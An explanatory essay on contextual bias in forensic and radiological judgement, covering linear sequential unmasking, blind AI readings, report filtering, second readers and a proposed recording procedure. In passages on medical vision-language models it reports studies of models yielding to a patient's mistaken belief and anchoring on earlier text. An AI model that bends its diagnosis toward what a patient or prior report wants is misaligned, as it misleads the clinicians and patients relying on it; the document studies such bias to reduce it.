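Forensic scientists have developed the idea of delayed context furthest, partly because FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) explain in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* that the examiners had studied his prints alongside the one from the crime scene without first analysing each alone. The examiners who verified the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion. *Biased and Biasing* notes that the FBI later emphasised a linear approach partly in response to this case.

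Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out such an approach, called linear sequential unmasking. For a fingerprint, it works as follows:

1. A case manager holds back information that is irrelevant to the comparison, such as a suspect's confession.
2. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene alone, and records its features and a level of confidence in each judgement.
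3. The examiner receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. The examiner may revise uncertain judgements from the first analysis, but must document every change. Changing a confident judgement requires a review by another examiner who doesn't know the result, or the laboratory forbids it altogether.

Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method in 2021 to forensic work that doesn't involve comparing patterns. The examiner still starts with the evidence, then sees other information in an order based on how strongly it could sway them, how open it is to interpretation, and how relevant it is to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. They rate another examiner's decision about the same material 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance.

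That last rating doesn't transfer to radiology. A fever makes it more likely that a shadow is pneumonia, whereas a suspect's confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. An old report is also relevant to whether a nodule has grown. A radiology department could adopt the order and the record-keeping, but it couldn't discard most of the context.

The evidence on whether the order of information protects the final decision is discouraging. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) asked people who investigate deaths to judge four fatal gunshot wounds. Some of the 252 respondents saw the autopsy photographs first, and others started with a story and scene photographs. The story pointed to suicide for some participants and to homicide for others. Participants answered after each stage and could not change their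 earlier answers.

When the published results for all four cases are added up, 74% of final decisions matched the story when the autopsy came first (193 of 262), compared with 52% when the story came first (141 of 272). Starting with the physical evidence therefore didn't make people less responsive to context. They may have given more weight to whatever they saw last. The comparison is rough because about a third to just over half of the answers were missing, depending on the group and the case.

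But following the story was often correct. In one version of a case, police opened fire on an armed security guard, and in the other, they lost sight of her and then heard a single shot. These accounts are strong evidence about how she died, so changing an answer because of them isn't necessarily anchoring.

Recording the first answers made it possible to see how they changed. In the fourth case, 20 people in one group judged from the autopsy photographs that the death was a homicide, and none judged it a suicide. After reading the suicide story, two chose homicide and 19 chose suicide. A hospital that stored only final reports would have no record of such a reversal, and the radiologist might not remember it accurately.

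### Blind readings by a model

Once a radiologist has read "pneumonia?" in the clinical history, the hospital can get a reading without that influence only by giving the film to someone else or waiting until the radiologist forgets the case. A model without stored memory starts each session with only its trained parameters and the prompt, so an old report left out of the prompt can't influence the answer. The software can then run the same model on the same film in a new session with the report included.

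The software also has to remove clues from file names and labels on the film, and stop the model from looking up the patient's record. Even then, the answer may not come from the image. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a model that tended to give a generic explanation for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, even when the researchers had masked the lesion. In one test, it gave that diagnosis in 88% of cases instead of abstaining. A blind reading therefore needs a separate check with blank or masked images.

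The paper proposes "describe-then-decide" prompting, in which the model describes the image before it makes a diagnosis. This is a truly blind first pass only if the description comes from a session without the clinical text. What happens to the description afterwards matters too. If the software leaves a first answer in the prompt and then adds the history, the model chooses its second answer from:

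p(second answer | film, history, first answer)

When a model gives both answers in one session, the first becomes part of the context for the second. A model that has learned to keep its text consistent may then stick to its first answer, much as the estimates of Tversky and Kahneman's students stayed close to the result of their own unfinished multiplication. To avoid this, the software should save the first answer separately and start a new session for the second.

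*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) keeps the original text in the prompt but has the model write a filtered version of it, then list what it sees in the image before choosing an answer. The method relies on models paying more attention to recent text, which should weaken the influence of the original. But a mistake in the filtered version or the list of findings would also be recent, so the model could anchor on that instead.

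Two separate sessions also provide the two probabilities needed to calculate how much weight the model gave the report. The software could flag a film for a closer look if the report moved the model's odds much further than such reports usually justify. This assumes the model's probabilities are meaningful, which developers would have to check against confirmed diagnoses.

A model's blind answer, made from the image alone, is usually more useful as a check on its answer with context than as a replacement for it. In the swap experiment by Restrepo and colleagues, matching text raised GPT-5's score by 16 points over the film alone, and swapped text lowered it by 49. Always withholding the text would have improved its average accuracy only if more than 16/(16 + 49), or about 25%, of the texts had been wrong in this way.

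### Filtering old reports

A less drastic remedy is to remove only the parts of an old report that don't fit the current film. *SURE-Med* (Gu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes such a filter in a system that drafts chest X-ray reports. The filter takes at most two earlier reports, splits them into sentences, and keeps those that mention at least one disease or device as present. A second model converts each sentence and the current films into lists of numbers and compares them, and the filter discards sentences whose similarity to the films is below a threshold. The threshold is higher for findings that were in the older report but not in the more recent one, because they have probably gone.

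The gains on MIMIC-CXR were small. In the table, precision is the share of reported findings that were correct, recall is the share of true findings that the system reported, and F1 combines the two.

| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| Same threshold for all findings | 51.5% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Higher threshold for vanished findings | 52.7% | 51.6% | 52.1% |

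In one example, the filter removed an outdated mention of a fracture but kept mentions of the patient's medical devices, and the system correctly reported that the devices hadn't moved. Gu and colleagues didn't test deliberately false reports, so the results don't show how well the filter prevents anchoring. They also scored the drafts against radiologists' reports, which may contain copied mistakes.

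The filter should work best against reports that are obviously wrong for the film, such as another patient's. It is less suited to catching alliterative errors. If a harmless shadow looked like a tumour to the last radiologist, the word "tumour" will probably also match the new film, and the filter will keep it. The filter would discard "the upper lungs are clear" because that sentence mentions no disease. Discarding it might help the man with the hidden nodule, unless the drafting model treated the old report's omission of a nodule as evidence that there wasn't one.

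Filtering can also remove useful history. A drafting model can't report that a collapsed lung has recovered if the filter removed last month's record of the collapse. Keeping the original report available to the radiologist would reduce this risk.

### Separating the conversation from the diagnosis

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) tried having one model talk to the patient and another make the diagnosis. They turned 1,273 medical exam questions into conversations with a simulated patient. In the biased version, the patient believed a wrong answer and emphasised the symptoms that supported it, without leaving out the others. After three rounds, either the same model or OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini read the whole conversation and chose an answer.

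| Model that talked to the patient | Same model diagnosed: neutral patient, biased patient | o1-mini diagnosed: neutral patient, biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0%, 25.0% | 78.5%, 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8%, 65.8% | 81.0%, 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3%, 73.8% | 85.2%, 72.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2%, 85.1% | (same model) |

Zuo and colleagues conclude that separating the two tasks makes diagnosis more robust. But separating them also meant replacing most of the models with a better one, which alone could explain the gains. When o1-mini did both tasks, it scored 85.1% with the biased patient, higher than any pair of models. GPT-4o, the strongest of the original six, did slightly worse when paired with o1-mini.

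The patient's bias also lowered accuracy more in the pairs, by 5.5 to 14.8 points when o1-mini read another model's conversation, compared with 2.1 points when it held the conversation itself. o1-mini may have asked better questions than the other models, or their replies may have passed on the patient's mistaken belief. Separating the tasks also didn't blind o1-mini to that belief, because the transcript still contained everything the patient had said. A better test would use the same model for the conversation and the diagnosis, in separate sessions, and give the second session only a neutral list of symptoms and test results.

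### Why a second reader may not help

Hospitals often have a second person read the images to catch mistakes. If two readers each err in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both err in 1% of cases. But if a misleading history causes all of their errors, both err in the same 10% of cases, and the second reading doesn't catch any of the errors.

Most situations are probably in between. Suppose the history is misleading in 10% of cases, and each reader errs in 55% of those cases and 5% of the others. Each reader's overall error rate is still 10%. If nothing else links their errors, both readers are wrong in 3.3% of cases (0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05²), and more than 90% of these shared errors involve a misleading history.

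Now suppose the second reader doesn't receive the history, and errs in 13% of cases whether or not the history is misleading. Both readers are then wrong in only 1.3% of cases. Withholding the history makes the second reader less accurate but the pair more accurate, provided someone can resolve their disagreements correctly. Withholding it can't prevent errors that both readers make because the abnormality is faint.

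The second reader also needs to be unaware of the first reader's conclusion. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that there is little research on this kind of blinding, and that European screening guidance used to recommend it but no longer does outside research studies. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two radiologists independently read each of 99,013 screening mammograms. The first reader found 616 cancers. The second recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading was clearly useful, but the study had no comparison group of unblinded readers, so it cannot show how much the blinding contributed.

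An AI model can serve as a second reader too, but its errors may overlap with the radiologist's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information. If the same hazy patch influenced both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own judgment, the radiologist counts it twice. The radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight in general, which would partly offset the double counting.

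### When AI advice displaces the history

A model that hasn't seen the history can't be misled by it, so its reading should complement the radiologist's. But the reading can also distract the radiologist from the history, as the AI prediction did in the *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* chest X-ray experiment. Researchers at INSEAD compared the radiologists' judgements with a benchmark that used all the information.

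When radiologists saw the AI prediction, they moved further from the benchmark in the cases where the history was most valuable. A more precise reading of the film leaves less for the history to add, so some reduction in its influence is reasonable. But the radiologists reduced its contribution by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify.

The loss occurred in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in all but the most skilled groups of radiologists. Radiologists didn't seem to make less effort, but they engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI prediction. This looks like anchoring on the prediction, although the result depends on how good the benchmark is. The finding suggests showing the prediction only after the radiologist has used the history. That may not be enough, since radiologists in the Milan experiment followed wrong advice almost as often when it came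 after their own reading.

### A procedure for reading and recording

The following procedure combines blind readings with a record of each change. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure. The software should lock each answer before it shows the next piece of information.

| Step | Reader | What the reader receives | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, first session | Current film and a fixed list of questions | Probability and location of each finding |
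| 2 | Radiologist | Current film, age and sex | Findings and confidence in each |
| 3 | Radiologist | Clinical history, then a second look at the film | Each change and the detail that prompted it |
| 4 | Radiologist | Old films, then old reports | Each change and whether a film or a report prompted it |
| 5 | Model, new session | Current film, history and old reports, but not its first answer | Probability of each finding |
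| 6 | Radiologist | Both model answers, with large differences marked | Further changes and the final report |
| 7 | Second radiologist, if the first reversed a confident judgement | Current film, age and sex | Independent reading, before the two discuss the case |

Old films come before old reports in step 4 because radiologists can judge the films for themselves, and because in Aideyan, Berbaum and Smith's experiment reports added little once readers had seen the films. Whoever chooses the type of scan still needs the history beforehand. If that person also reads the images, step 2 isn't blind, and the record should include this.

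Following all seven steps for every film would take too long, so a hospital could start with a random sample. Once biopsies or later scans have established the diagnoses, it could count how many readings each kind of context corrected and how many it made wrong. If old reports corrected 30 readings and made 10 wrong, for example, withholding them would do more harm than good, but the 10 errors would show which kinds of case need a blind second reader.
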